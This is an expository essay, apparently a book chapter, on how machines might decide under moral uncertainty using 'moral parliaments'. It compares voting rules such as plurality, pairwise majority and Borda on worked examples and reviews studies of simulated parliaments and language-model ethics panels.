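Ecoffet and Lehman compared tactical and honest delegates in experiments published in 2021. An agent moved around a small grid on which a runaway trolley was heading for 1 to 10 people. The agent could let the trolley continue or divert it by reaching a switch. In some versions, the agent could also push a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology counted only harm that the agent caused.

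In the tactical method, called Nash voting, each theory had its own neural network and an equal budget of votes to use over an episode. At every step, the networks voted for or against each available movement. The votes were weighted by the credence in each theory, and the agent made the movement with the highest total. Each network learned to use its budget in the way that best served its theory.

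Ecoffet and Lehman weighted the votes rather than the budgets so that a theory could not gain influence by splitting into variants. Suppose the budgets were weighted instead, and each vote used up the square of its size from the budget. A theory with a budget of 0.6 could cast a vote of about 0.77, which would beat the 0.63 that its rival could cast with a budget of 0.4. But if the rival split into two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, their votes would add up to 0.89 and they would win.

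In the simplest version, diverting the trolley harmed one person and leaving it on course harmed X people. Under Nash voting, the size of X did not affect the agent's choice. Both networks used all their votes whatever the stakes, so the theory with the higher credence always prevailed. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the networks had no advance information about how many people the second would involve, they learned to save votes in low-stakes cases. The result was then somewhat sensitive to the stakes, much as bargaining works better when there are more decisions to trade.

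Another version offered a compromise.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never selected the middle option. The delegate whose theory had more credence could impose its favourite, so it had no reason to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the networks against opponents whose theory varied at random, which made it harder to learn the perfect response. The agent now sometimes compromised, which supports their view that knowledge of the opponent was part of the problem.

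Their honest method, variance voting, calculates each theory's votes from each action's expected value under that theory, rescaled to give every theory the same average variance. The networks don't choose their votes. This method selected the compromise, diverting the trolley, whenever the two credences were fairly close. For example, in a single decision with X at 6 and equal credences, diverting the trolley has an average value of 0.43 after rescaling, against −0.20 for doing nothing and −0.22 for pushing the man.

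Variance voting also responded to the stakes in the simple version with two options. Normalising variance within a single two-option choice can't achieve this, but Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over many situations, so a theory's votes could be larger than usual when X was high and smaller when it was low.

But honest voting had a fault that Nash voting avoided in these experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple version, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but in many cases adding it changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The new action increased utilitarianism's variance far more than deontology's, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian votes on the other two actions.

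The effect is large even in a single decision. With five people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley if it has more than 50% credence in utilitarianism, but adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 89%. Both theories rank the doomsday action last, so a designer could delete it before the vote, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

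The experiments used small networks in a toy world, with values that the experimenters chose and only one training run for each variant. But the failures to compromise and to respond to stakes are easy to explain from the incentives, so they don't depend much on the details of the training. Other results were less stable. Nash voting often failed to settle into an equilibrium, just as the two blocs fail to under the Borda rule above. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggested, but did not test, that a network might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rival so that the rival uses up its votes.

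## What makes a machine's moral decision robust

A decision is robust to changes in an input if it stays the same when that input varies within stated limits. A machine that decides by moral parliament has at least five inputs worth varying: the voting rule, the credences, the list of options, the theories' rankings of those options, and the choice of which theories have delegates. A decision can stay the same after a large change to one input but change after a small change to another, so we learn little from calling it robust unless we name the input.

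Suppose a program runs Julia's parliament, with 35 delegates for utilitarianism, 34 for common-sense morality and 31 for deontology. The table shows its verdicts in this original setup and after each of four changes.

| Change | Plurality | Pairwise majority | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Convict | Retrial | Retrial |
| 16 delegates move from deontology to utilitarianism | Convict | Convict | Retrial |
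| Two slightly worse versions of conviction join the list | Convict | Retrial | Convict |
| The program swaps common-sense morality's first two choices by mistake | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit |
| Common-sense morality has no delegates | Convict | Convict | Convict |

The decision to hold a retrial is not robust to the voting rule, since plurality voting leads to Smith's conviction instead. It is fairly robust to changes in the credences. For the retrial to lose, 16 delegates must move to utilitarianism under pairwise majority voting, or 20 to deontology under the Borda rule. The conviction under plurality voting depends on a single vote.

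The Borda verdict withstands the largest shift in credence, but adding two pointless options overturns it. Suppose the program also lists convicting Smith with a £10 fine and convicting him with a £20 fine, and every theory ranks both just below plain conviction. Conviction then gets 270 points and the retrial 264. Under pairwise majority voting, the retrial still beats every version of conviction by 65 to 35.

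Bad options can also shift influence between theories. Tarsney imagines a million options, only a hundred of which are any good according to all ten theories. Nine theories rank all the bad options, while the tenth treats them as equally bad. If the machine rescales the Borda scores to equal variance, the tenth theory's preferences among the good options count about 58 times as much as those of another theory with the same credence. Tarsney says that the tenth theory's favourite would win even if the theory had only 1% credence, but it would need about 1.7% if the other nine ranked the good options in exactly the opposite order. Still, a theory shouldn't gain influence by treating options that nobody would choose as equally bad.

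Mistakes in the rankings are more dangerous in a moral parliament than in an election, because one mistake about a theory changes the ballots of all its delegates. If the program wrongly ranks acquittal above a retrial for common-sense morality, 34 ballots change and the verdict under every rule becomes acquittal. Six possible mistakes swap two neighbouring options in a single theory's ranking. Three of them change the plurality verdict and two change the Borda verdict. One of the six creates a cycle under pairwise majority, so Simpson–Kramer is needed to pick a winner, and three of the six change its verdict.

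A program can calculate how much credence a missing theory would need to change the result, even though it can't list theories that its designers never thought of. A theory that ranked the retrial last would need at least 23% of the total credence to defeat the retrial under pairwise majority voting, and 16% under the Borda rule. A theory that ranked the retrial first would need only about 1% to stop conviction from winning under plurality voting.

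### Before the vote

The rankings come from earlier steps that also combine conflicting considerations. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of each option and uses them to compare the options. In moral assessment, it works out which options are permissible. In moral decision, it selects one and carries it out.

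They also distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the features of an option into one overall value. Uncertainty aggregation takes a probability-weighted average of evaluations across possible circumstances and moral theories. Choice aggregation turns several rankings into a collective choice. A moral parliament that votes on rankings therefore applies choice aggregation to moral uncertainty, whereas they use the probability-weighted average for it.

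Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Removing it respects norms that protect children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up violates those norms but preserves the document, and the photograph is also in the public domain. Leaving it up therefore has two features in its favour, and removing it has one. If an option needs two favourable features to be permissible, the program may only leave the post up, but if a single unfavourable feature rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The choice between these standards comes before any delegate votes, so comparing voting rules would not show how much depends on it. They conclude that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision.

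### Robust rules and robust decisions

Errors in rankings also arise when a program has to predict the preferences of human voters. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) worked with a charity that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered about 100 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. A program learned to predict each person's ranking of hundreds of organisations and got about 90% of pairwise comparisons right.

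Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule that would probably give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They proved that the Borda rule does this for any two options whose average scores are moderately far apart, and that the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Pairwise methods such as Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method fail a similar test. The counterexample follows the same pattern as the earlier parliament, where 51 delegates rank the options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. If the program swaps A and B on two of the 51 ballots, A's 51-to-49 win over B becomes a 49-to-51 loss, while B's Borda lead changes only from 149–102 to 151–100.

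This is good evidence for using Borda when there are many voters and a program's errors about their rankings are independent. It applies poorly to Julia's parliament, where a hundred delegates share only three rankings.

Other definitions of a robust rule favour other rules. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, in *Modal Ranking*, look for a rule that recovers the correct ranking from a large collection of noisy ones, whatever reasonable form the noise takes. They adopt the ranking that occurs most often. Julia's most common ballot is the utilitarian one, so this rule would convict Smith. But its model fits moral theories badly, because they are rival hypotheses about what is right, and there is no reason to treat them as noisy copies of one true ranking. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) requires that at least one voter agree with the collective decision more often than not, however the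 voters' choices are distributed. The rules that meet this requirement are weighted majority rules without ties.

### A map of the credences

To see where the voting rules agree, we can keep Julia's three rankings fixed and vary her credences. Let u be her credence in utilitarianism, c in common-sense morality and d in deontology, with u + c + d = 1. Each division of credence is a point in an equilateral triangle, where each corner represents certainty in a different theory.

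As before, the retrial wins by pairwise majority unless u or d is more than ½. Under the Borda rule, conviction scores 2u and acquittal c + 2d. The retrial gets one point from every delegate and a second from each common-sense delegate, so it scores 1 + c. The table gives the condition for each verdict to win and the share of the triangle where it holds.

| Rule | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|
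| Plurality | u is largest: 1/3 | c is largest: 1/3 | d is largest: 1/3 |
| Pairwise majority | u > ½: 1/4 | Otherwise: 1/2 | d > ½: 1/4 |
| Borda | 2u > 1 + c: 1/6 | Otherwise: 7/12 | d > ½: 1/4 |

By symmetry, plurality voting gives a conviction on a third of the triangle. The part where u is more than ½ is a smaller triangle with sides half as long, so it has a quarter of the area. Utilitarianism therefore leads without a majority on 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of the triangle, where plurality voting gives a conviction and pairwise majority voting gives a retrial. Deontology leads without a majority on another 1/12, where plurality voting gives an acquittal and pairwise majority voting again gives a retrial. In total, the two rules give different outcomes on 1/6 of the triangle.

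Borda and pairwise majority disagree only where u is more than ½ but 2u is less than 1 + c. The line 2u = 1 + c crosses the small triangle from the point where u and d are both ½ to the point where u is 2/3 and c is 1/3. It cuts off a third of one side and therefore a third of the small triangle's area, which is 1/12 of the whole triangle. Plurality and Borda disagree throughout this region and the earlier ones, which don't overlap with it, so they disagree on 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 of the whole triangle. All three rules agree on the other three quarters.

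These fractions describe Julia's rankings, with every division of credence counted equally. They don't measure how often the rules disagree about moral problems in general. For example, a cycle of majorities is impossible with Julia's rankings, but Jason's three rankings produce one whenever no theory has half of the credence, which is the case in a quarter of the triangle.

*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) considers large three-candidate elections in which every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. Plurality and Borda select the same winner in 82.4% of these elections, compared with 75% on Julia's map. Under the same kind of assumption, *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) finds that one election in 16 has no Condorcet winner. In the rest, plurality selects the Condorcet winner 88.1% of the time, compared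 with 83.3% on the map.

### When the rules agree

When several voting rules select the same act, we can conclude that the act is sound only if the inputs are right, the rules are a fair selection, and each rule's verdict is separate evidence.

All three rules use the same inputs, so a mistake in the inputs affects all of them. The rules disagree on Julia's true profile but agree when the program misreads common-sense morality or leaves it out, so in this case agreement is a sign of an error in the inputs.

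Designers can also build a system in which the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Kahng and colleagues point out that the earlier system based on the Moral Machine data condenses its voters' preferences into a single model, on which almost all reasonable rules give the same result. But they warn that condensing the preferences may significantly reduce accuracy.

In ordinary elections, whether voting rules agree depends mostly on how the voters are divided. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds that the rules often select the same winner because most elections have a Condorcet winner. When there is no strong Condorcet winner, the rules agree much less often, except for instant-runoff and the two-round runoff, which still agree 82% of the time. Those two rules work in nearly the same way, so their agreement adds little independent support for the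 result.

The choice of rules also affects how often they all agree. Antiplurality selects the option that the fewest delegates rank last. None of Julia's theories ranks the retrial last, so antiplurality selects the retrial whatever the credences are. Adding it to the other three rules reduces the area of complete agreement from three quarters of the triangle to one third. Someone who wants to report that "all the rules agree" can often do so by choosing which rules to run.

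Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't show that a decision is more likely to be right when several voting rules agree on it. The theorem concerns voters who judge a yes-or-no question independently and are each more likely than not to be right. A majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as their number grows. For example, if three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. But if all three always vote alike, their majority is right only 70% of the time. Rules that count the same ballots are closer to voters who always vote alike, and nobody has shown that any of the rules is right more often than not. The theorem doesn't apply to the delegates either, since all 35 utilitarians share one opinion.

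When the voting rules agree, the decision doesn't depend on which one the machine uses. Anyone who objects to the decision has to challenge the credences, the rankings or the list.

### When the rules disagree

Disagreement among voting rules shows that a decision is arbitrary only if the rules are equally well supported, and they may not be. If plurality voting is a bad rule because it ignores everything below first place, its result against Smith is no reason to doubt the retrial. Tarsney observes that a charge of arbitrariness is hard to prove, because some argument can be made for almost any rule. The question is then whether that argument is good enough.

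Disagreement can also come from a near tie. In Julia's case, it disappears if one utilitarian delegate moves to common-sense morality, so it reflects the closeness of the plurality vote more than any deep conflict. Other disagreements occur without a near tie. Suppose 58 delegates are utilitarians and 42 follow common-sense morality. Conviction beats the retrial 58 to 42 in a majority vote, but the retrial wins the Borda count 142 to 116. Small changes in credence won't reconcile these results, because the choice between them depends on whether delegates' lower rankings may outweigh a majority.

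Even when the rules disagree, they may narrow the choice. At Julia's actual credences, none of the three rules acquits.

### Being unsure about the rule

Someone who can't decide between voting rules might give each rule some credence and count each rule's verdict as a vote. But that vote also needs a rule, and she may be unsure which one to use. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should You Look Before You Leap*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine.

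MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person might be uncertain at any given level without being able to be uncertain at every level at once. People can reason through only a few levels. They provisionally propose going up the levels until one reaches a theory one has no doubts about, and then following it. They concede that this instruction applies even to people who reject it, but argue that every theory must impose something similar. A program's designers, by contrast, choose the level at which it stops.

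Sometimes the regress ends by itself. Suppose the program has 60% credence in plurality, 20% in pairwise majority and 20% in Borda. On Julia's profile, plurality ranks conviction first, the retrial second and acquittal last. Pairwise majority and Borda both put the retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last.

If these rankings are used as ballots, plurality and pairwise majority select conviction by 60 to 40, while Borda selects the retrial by 140 points to 120. The rules still give different results, so the program holds another vote. Plurality and pairwise majority, which together have 80% of the credence, now both rank conviction above the retrial, so all three rules select conviction. Further votes don't change the result. If plurality had started with less than half of the credence, all three rules would have selected the retrial in the first vote among rules.

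The levels may not always settle like this. The answer also depends on credences in voting rules, which are even harder to justify than credences in moral theories.

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a method that doesn't use such credences. It divides the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and picks the rule with the smallest expected difference between the two results. However, methods of picking rules are subject to impossibility results, as voting rules are. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats all voters alike can jointly satisfy three conditions they consider natural. One condition is that reversing every voter's ranking should also reverse the chosen scoring rule, so that plurality becomes antiplurality. Any method that satisfies this condition can turn a set of monotonic rules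 into a procedure that isn't monotonic.

Their method also needs a list of candidate rules, and it suits referees or voters better than delegates. A different panel of referees might have judged the same papers, so it makes sense to ask whether the result would change. Delegates, however, only represent credences. In a parliament of a million delegates, random halves would contain almost the same proportion of delegates for each theory, so nearly every rule would look consistent.

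### What a machine can do about it

The simplest response is to fix a voting rule in advance, so that no one can try several and keep the one that gives the answer they want. Berker and colleagues see a similar benefit in formal methods of picking rules, which can prevent a powerful person from changing the rule for their own advantage. But a fixed rule hides disagreement between rules unless the machine also records what the others would have selected, and it does not protect against a bad list or a misread theory.

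A designer can also require a margin, for instance by having the machine act on a pairwise majority only if no shift of five percentage points of credence would change the verdict. Julia's retrial passes this test easily, but 19% of the credence divisions on her map fail it, because u or d is within five points of ½. A margin protects against small errors in credence, but not against clear conflicts such as the one with 58 and 42 delegates. The designer also needs to specify what the machine does when no option has the required margin.

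The machine could then ask a person. Baum and Slavkovik suggest this when no option is permissible, along with choosing the least objectionable option or postponing the action. If the machine asked whenever the three rules disagreed, it would ask on a quarter of Julia's map. The person would still have to decide, but could notice a missing option or a misread theory, which comparing the rules can't reveal.

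A robot in a burning building may not have time to ask, however. Delegates can also rank waiting against the other options. For example, Julia's retrial would put off the verdict, and her deontological delegates prefer to acquit Smith now. Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions belong to a particular person. If someone considers nudity wrong and wants her phone to block such images, an average of other users' views shouldn't override her.

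The remaining response is to randomise. The machine draws one delegate at random and takes that delegate's first choice, a rule that *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) calls random dictator. This is proportional chances voting without the bargaining. A shift of one percentage point in credence changes each option's chance of being chosen by at most one point, so there is no threshold at which a tiny change reverses the outcome.

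The verdict itself becomes less stable, though. If Julia's machine ran twice on the same case, it would reach the same verdict only about a third of the time. Drawing lots is easier to defend for breaking an exact tie, because the machine then has no better reason to favour either option.

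## What studies of simulated parliaments found

Julia's map shows where three voting rules disagree about one set of rankings. Finding out whether they disagree on other questions requires building and running more parliaments. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues proposed doing this by computer, using models of several people's moral values to vote on the options. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* applies the idea to health policy, where panels of real people can be slow and expensive, and a few members may dominate the discussion.

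In some simulated parliaments, a program calculates each delegate's ranking from a table of numbers. In others, a language model receives a description of a theory, argues for it and votes. Calculated rankings make it easy to compare voting rules, because the ballots stay fixed while the rule changes, but someone has to choose the numbers in the table.

### Dividing a budget

Rethink Priorities built its main parliament tool for people deciding how to give money away. Each worldview is a set of numbers from 0 to 1 for the importance of things such as fish, future people, justice and avoiding risk. Each of 19 hypothetical projects has numbers for whom it helps, how much good it would do if it worked, and how likely it is to work. The tool combines these numbers to calculate each project's value under each worldview. The delegates vote by those values, so they cannot misunderstand their theory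 or change their minds.

In one run, the organisation modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds, roughly the share found in a 2019 survey of the movement. The delegates considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Method | Where the money goes |
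|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Instant-runoff | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Many projects |
| Nash bargaining | Many projects |

Rethink Priorities concludes that no division of the money is clearly best and that the choice of method matters a lot. That is true of the methods as the tool runs them, but delegates have different options under different methods. Rethink Priorities explains elsewhere that delegates using instant-runoff or the Borda rule vote on single projects and the winner gets the whole budget, so neither method could have produced a split. Delegates using approval voting compare ways of splitting the budget. The Borda rule was limited to single projects because comparing every possible split with every other would take too much computation.

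Two further settings push approval voting towards mixtures. By default, a delegate approves a split only if it is worth at least 80% as much to her as her ideal split. The tool also assumes diminishing returns, so a project's value grows with the square root of its funding. Suppose a delegate values two projects equally and no others. Giving everything to one is worth √1 = 1, while an even split is worth 2 × √½, or about 1.41. Funding only one project is therefore worth about 71% of her ideal, so she rejects it. She would reject every option that the Borda rule was allowed to consider. Rethink Priorities reports that the general pattern holds without diminishing returns, so this assumption cannot fully explain it, although the difference between the ballots remains.

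The same problem affects a smaller parliament that the organisation set up to divide money between farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. With equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, the Borda rule and instant-runoff both selected shrimp. Maximin gave all the money to chickens. Nash bargaining divided the money between chickens, shrimp and insects, and approval voting gave a similar result.

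This case can be checked roughly by hand. The worldviews differ mainly on how much welfare each animal is capable of. Some use Rethink Priorities' own estimates, and others use much lower ones based on features of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons. The table multiplies each estimate by the number of animals that $1 million would help. It leaves out the tool's adjustments for risk and for the chance that an animal has no feelings.

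| Animal | Number helped | Value, organisation's estimates | Value, nervous-system estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 23 million | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 200 million | 570,000 |

With 50 delegates for each column, shrimp score 250 Borda points, chickens 200, insects 150 and fish none. Maximin ranks the animals by their lower value and selects chickens, at 1.85 million against 1.32 million for shrimp. These few numbers are enough to reproduce the disagreement between the two methods.

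The Borda result is also fragile. Shrimp and chickens tie at 50 votes each in a direct comparison, and shrimp score higher under Borda only because half of the delegates rank insects between the two. Without insects on the list, shrimp and chickens would have 150 points each. All 100 delegates rank shrimp above insects, so an option that nobody should choose breaks the tie. Instant-runoff would also produce a tie in this simplified version. The actual parliament includes worldviews with different attitudes to risk, which may be why it had a clear winner.

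The bioethics parliament has six equally represented worldviews, including one that prioritises people in immediate danger and another that prioritises individuals' freedom to make their own health decisions. For infectious diseases, the Borda rule and instant-runoff both selected vaccine outreach. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gave slightly more than half of the money to vaccine projects, while maximin leaned more towards antiviral drugs, which two of the worldviews strongly favour. Adding utilitarians and delegates who want to transform health systems moved even more money to vaccines.

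The agreement between Borda and instant-runoff is a fair comparison because both rules were applied to the same single projects, but it covers only one decision. The projects are hypothetical, and the designers assumed that all of them would do about the same amount of good for someone who fully valued their effects. In the original tool, changing that kind of assumption could alter the result. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project to warn the public about threats to human existence, did badly under several methods. When the organisation multiplied the fund's benefits by ten, maximising expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

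Rethink Priorities acknowledges that such numbers were hard to choose. Its staff discussed them for many hours and often found several plausible ways to represent the same worldview. They chose default sizes for the projects partly because these gave intuitive rankings. That is sensible for a teaching tool, but it means the rankings are not independent evidence about what the theories imply. The organisation also doubts that its format suits deontologists, who may care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it has.

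### Self-driving cars

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, derived their credences from the answers of 51,122 visitors to the Moral Machine website who had completed all 13 dilemmas about a car with failing brakes. They defined six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. One utilitarian principle is to save the most lives, regardless of species, and one deontological principle is to save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

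A visitor's credence in a principle depended on how many of her choices clearly followed it. Kuilman and colleagues averaged these credences over all the visitors and filled a parliament of 100 delegates in proportion to the averages. They also built a separate parliament for each visitor. The delegates then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by the Borda rule and by My Favourite Theory, and the researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated.

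The Borda rule seemed to do better on average. But the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle, and Kuilman and colleagues do not call any rule significantly better. They also note that a good average is weak evidence of how a car would behave in a rare and terrible case.

The study's results also call for caution because each dilemma has only two options. The Borda rule and a majority vote can therefore differ only when some principles favour neither option, as the rule about legal crossing does when nobody is crossing legally. Delegates for such a principle give both options zero points under the Borda rule, so the study tests a way of abstaining that could be added to an ordinary majority vote.

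The measure of success also suits the Borda rule. If the six principles had equal numbers of delegates, the option with the higher Borda score would by definition be the one with the higher score on this measure, the number of principles it respects minus the number it violates. Any advantage the Borda rule has here is partly due to how the researchers defined success.

The way the researchers assigned delegates causes a further problem. Dividing a theory into variants gives it more delegates, because each variant earns its own credence from the same choices. This does not happen in an ordinary moral parliament. Suppose a visitor's choices fit each of three utilitarian principles 80% of the time and each of three deontological ones 50% of the time. The utilitarian principles together get 240/390 of the delegates, or about 62 out of 100. If the researchers had included only one utilitarian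 principle, it would have had 80/230, or about 35.

Counting choices across different dilemmas can also mislead. For example, Ann and Ben might each answer 13 dilemmas, some where following utilitarianism is easy and some where it is hard.

| Visitor | Easy dilemmas | Hard dilemmas | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 of 3 utilitarian | 4 of 10 utilitarian | 7 of 13 |
| Ben | 9 of 10 utilitarian | 1 of 3 utilitarian | 10 of 13 |

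Ann follows utilitarianism more often than Ben in both kinds of dilemma, but her overall score is lower because she faced more hard dilemmas. This is Simpson's paradox. Szabo and Modgil prove a related result about moral preferences collected in simulations. When a system ignores the context of people's answers, many ways of combining those answers violate the weak Pareto principle, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

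### A jury from three centuries

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) compares voting rules more directly. Freedman proposes that a language model write several answers to a question and that a jury of simulated people vote on which one the model gives. Developers could add new jurors as a society's values change, without retraining the model. Freedman tested this idea with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

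Each juror is a set of weights for six concerns: care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote ten answers to each of three questions: whether women should have the same rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union headed by the husband, and whether the state should punish people accused of witchcraft. Two fresh copies of the model then rated how far each answer upheld or rejected each concern, from 2 (upheld) to −2 (rejected). A juror's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's ratings, each multiplied by the juror's weight for that concern.

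For example, the table gives scores for three of the answers to the question about women's rights, using the average weights of the largest group in each of two centuries.

| Answer | 16th-century traditionalist | 21st-century progressive |
|---|---|---|
| No, because God set man over woman | 7.2 | −3.6 |
| Extend the vote in orderly steps to women who served in the war | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Yes, the same rights without conditions | −4.0 | 5.1 |

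Like Julia's retrial, the middle answer is neither group's favourite, but both prefer it to the other group's favourite. When juries had ten members from each century, plurality and instant-runoff most often selected the answer about God's order. The Borda rule most often selected the gradual extension of the vote, as did Copeland's method, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons. The rules split the same way on marriage. Plurality and instant-runoff favoured the answer in which the husband governs the household as a king governs his realm, while the other two favoured a milder answer in which he provides for his family and listens before he decides.

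Freedman drew 200 juries of each kind, with 30 members each, and recorded the most frequent winner under each rule. The next table shows how often all four rules had the same most frequent winner. It also gives the average correlation between jurors' rankings, which is 1 when all jurors agree and close to 0 when their rankings have little in common.

| Jury | Correlation between jurors | Questions on which the four rules agreed |
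|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 0.73 to 0.85 | 3 of 3 |
| 20th century | 0.08 to 0.09 | 3 of 3 |
| 21st century | 0.40 to 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| Mixed | 0.01 to 0.06 | 1 of 3 |

The four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases for the single-century juries but only one of three for the mixed jury, so Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups. The correlations make this less convincing. The 20th-century jurors disagreed with each other almost as much as the mixed ones, yet all four rules gave the same answer every time. The 21st-century jurors were much more alike, but the rules disagreed on two questions out of three. Whether the rules agree seems to depend on whether a compromise also attracts enough first choices, which a single measure of disagreement doesn't capture.

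Two rules can also share a most frequent winner but disagree on individual draws of a jury. When the 21st-century jury considered women's rights, plurality selected the same answer in all 200 draws, while the Borda rule selected it in 55% of them. The table lists this as agreement, although the rules gave different results in nearly half of the draws.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff because it is clone-proof. Language models tend to write clusters of similar answers, which could split the votes of like-minded jurors. Freedman therefore had Claude include near-copies in every list, but they were a weak test of vote splitting. Raters scored the two near-copies of the answer about God's order the same as the original, except for one point less on loyalty. Every juror who valued loyalty therefore ranked the original above both copies, and their votes did not split.

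The copies may have affected the Borda results instead. In both cases where the rules produced different winners on a 21st-century jury, the Borda winner had a copy on the list with exactly the same ratings. If the program always ranked the copy just below the winner, the copy would have helped the winner, as slightly worse versions of an option do under the Borda rule. On the marriage question, the answer with a copy won 94% of the Borda counts, while its rival won 51% of the draws under Copeland's method. Freedman did not rerun the votes without the copies, which would have shown how much they mattered. The copies cannot explain the mixed jury's disagreements in this way, because the Borda winners there had none.

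Freedman chose the jurors' average weights by hand and notes that this choice largely determines the winner for a uniform group. The results also come from only three questions. Still, they show that reasonable rules can select very different answers from the same ballots, and that the pattern in Julia's case can appear in a list of ten options that nobody designed to produce it.

Freedman also suggests that a jury could make AI systems safer, because a model that can only propose answers has less control than one that chooses the answer. But the model still writes the list of proposed answers, so this is plausible only if at least one of them is acceptable.

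### Panels of language models

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) simulated panel debates with a system called ADEPT. The system gives OpenAI's o3 model a detailed description of each panel member, including her principles, typical questions and the kinds of argument she should avoid. The members make opening statements, reply to each other and then vote in secret for one of a fixed set of policies.

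The case concerned a health region in England with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who would need one within 72 hours. Two panels of six considered the case. The second panel had a deontologist and a legal arbiter instead of the first panel's Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist.

| Policy | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessment: treat those most likely to survive, and allow doctors to move ventilators to other patients later | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
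| Tie-break lottery: rank patients by prognosis, and settle ties by a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health workers | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
| One-shot allocation: rank patients by prognosis, and never move a ventilator for another patient's benefit | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
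| Essential workers: give them extra points, and allow reallocation | None | None |

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. Zohny writes in the summary that the new members changed the final positions of all four members who stayed, but according to the vote tables, only three of them changed their votes. Zohny presents the experiment as evidence that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome. Here, the change in membership altered the reasons and the coalition but not the policy or the tally.

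The consequentialist's change of mind is the most interesting for a moral parliament. On the first panel, it calculated that reassessment would save six to nine more patients than the policies without reallocation. On the second, after hearing the legal arbiter, it gave more weight to lawsuits, public trust and harm to staff, and concluded that the lottery was better. This could count as good consequentialist reasoning, since those are real consequences, but the facts of the case had not changed, so at least one of the two rankings must have left out something that matters under the theory. If a designer had collected the consequentialist's ballot only once, the result would have depended on which other participants it had heard.

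Zohny ran each panel only once, at a setting that makes the model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the changes might have occurred even with the same six members. The panels also mix moral theories with people who have a role in the decision, such as the nurse, and give each member one vote, so they don't represent anybody's credences.

The members named only their first choice, which limits what one can conclude about voting rules. Four first choices out of six are an absolute majority, so the lottery would win under plurality and pairwise majority and could lose only under Borda. On the second panel, one-shot allocation would beat the lottery by 14 Borda points to 12 if the lottery's four supporters all ranked one-shot allocation second and the other two members ranked the lottery last. That seems unlikely, because the deontologist firmly rejected both policies that allow reallocation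 and so would probably have ranked the lottery second. Determining the Borda result would require a full ranking from each member.

### How discussion changes the ballots

Discussion may also push delegates in a consistent direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

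The groups were more willing to break the rule in personal dilemmas, where the agent harms someone directly, for example by pushing one person to his death to save five. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 1.8, but made no significant difference in impersonal ones, such as diverting a trolley with a switch. All six models showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

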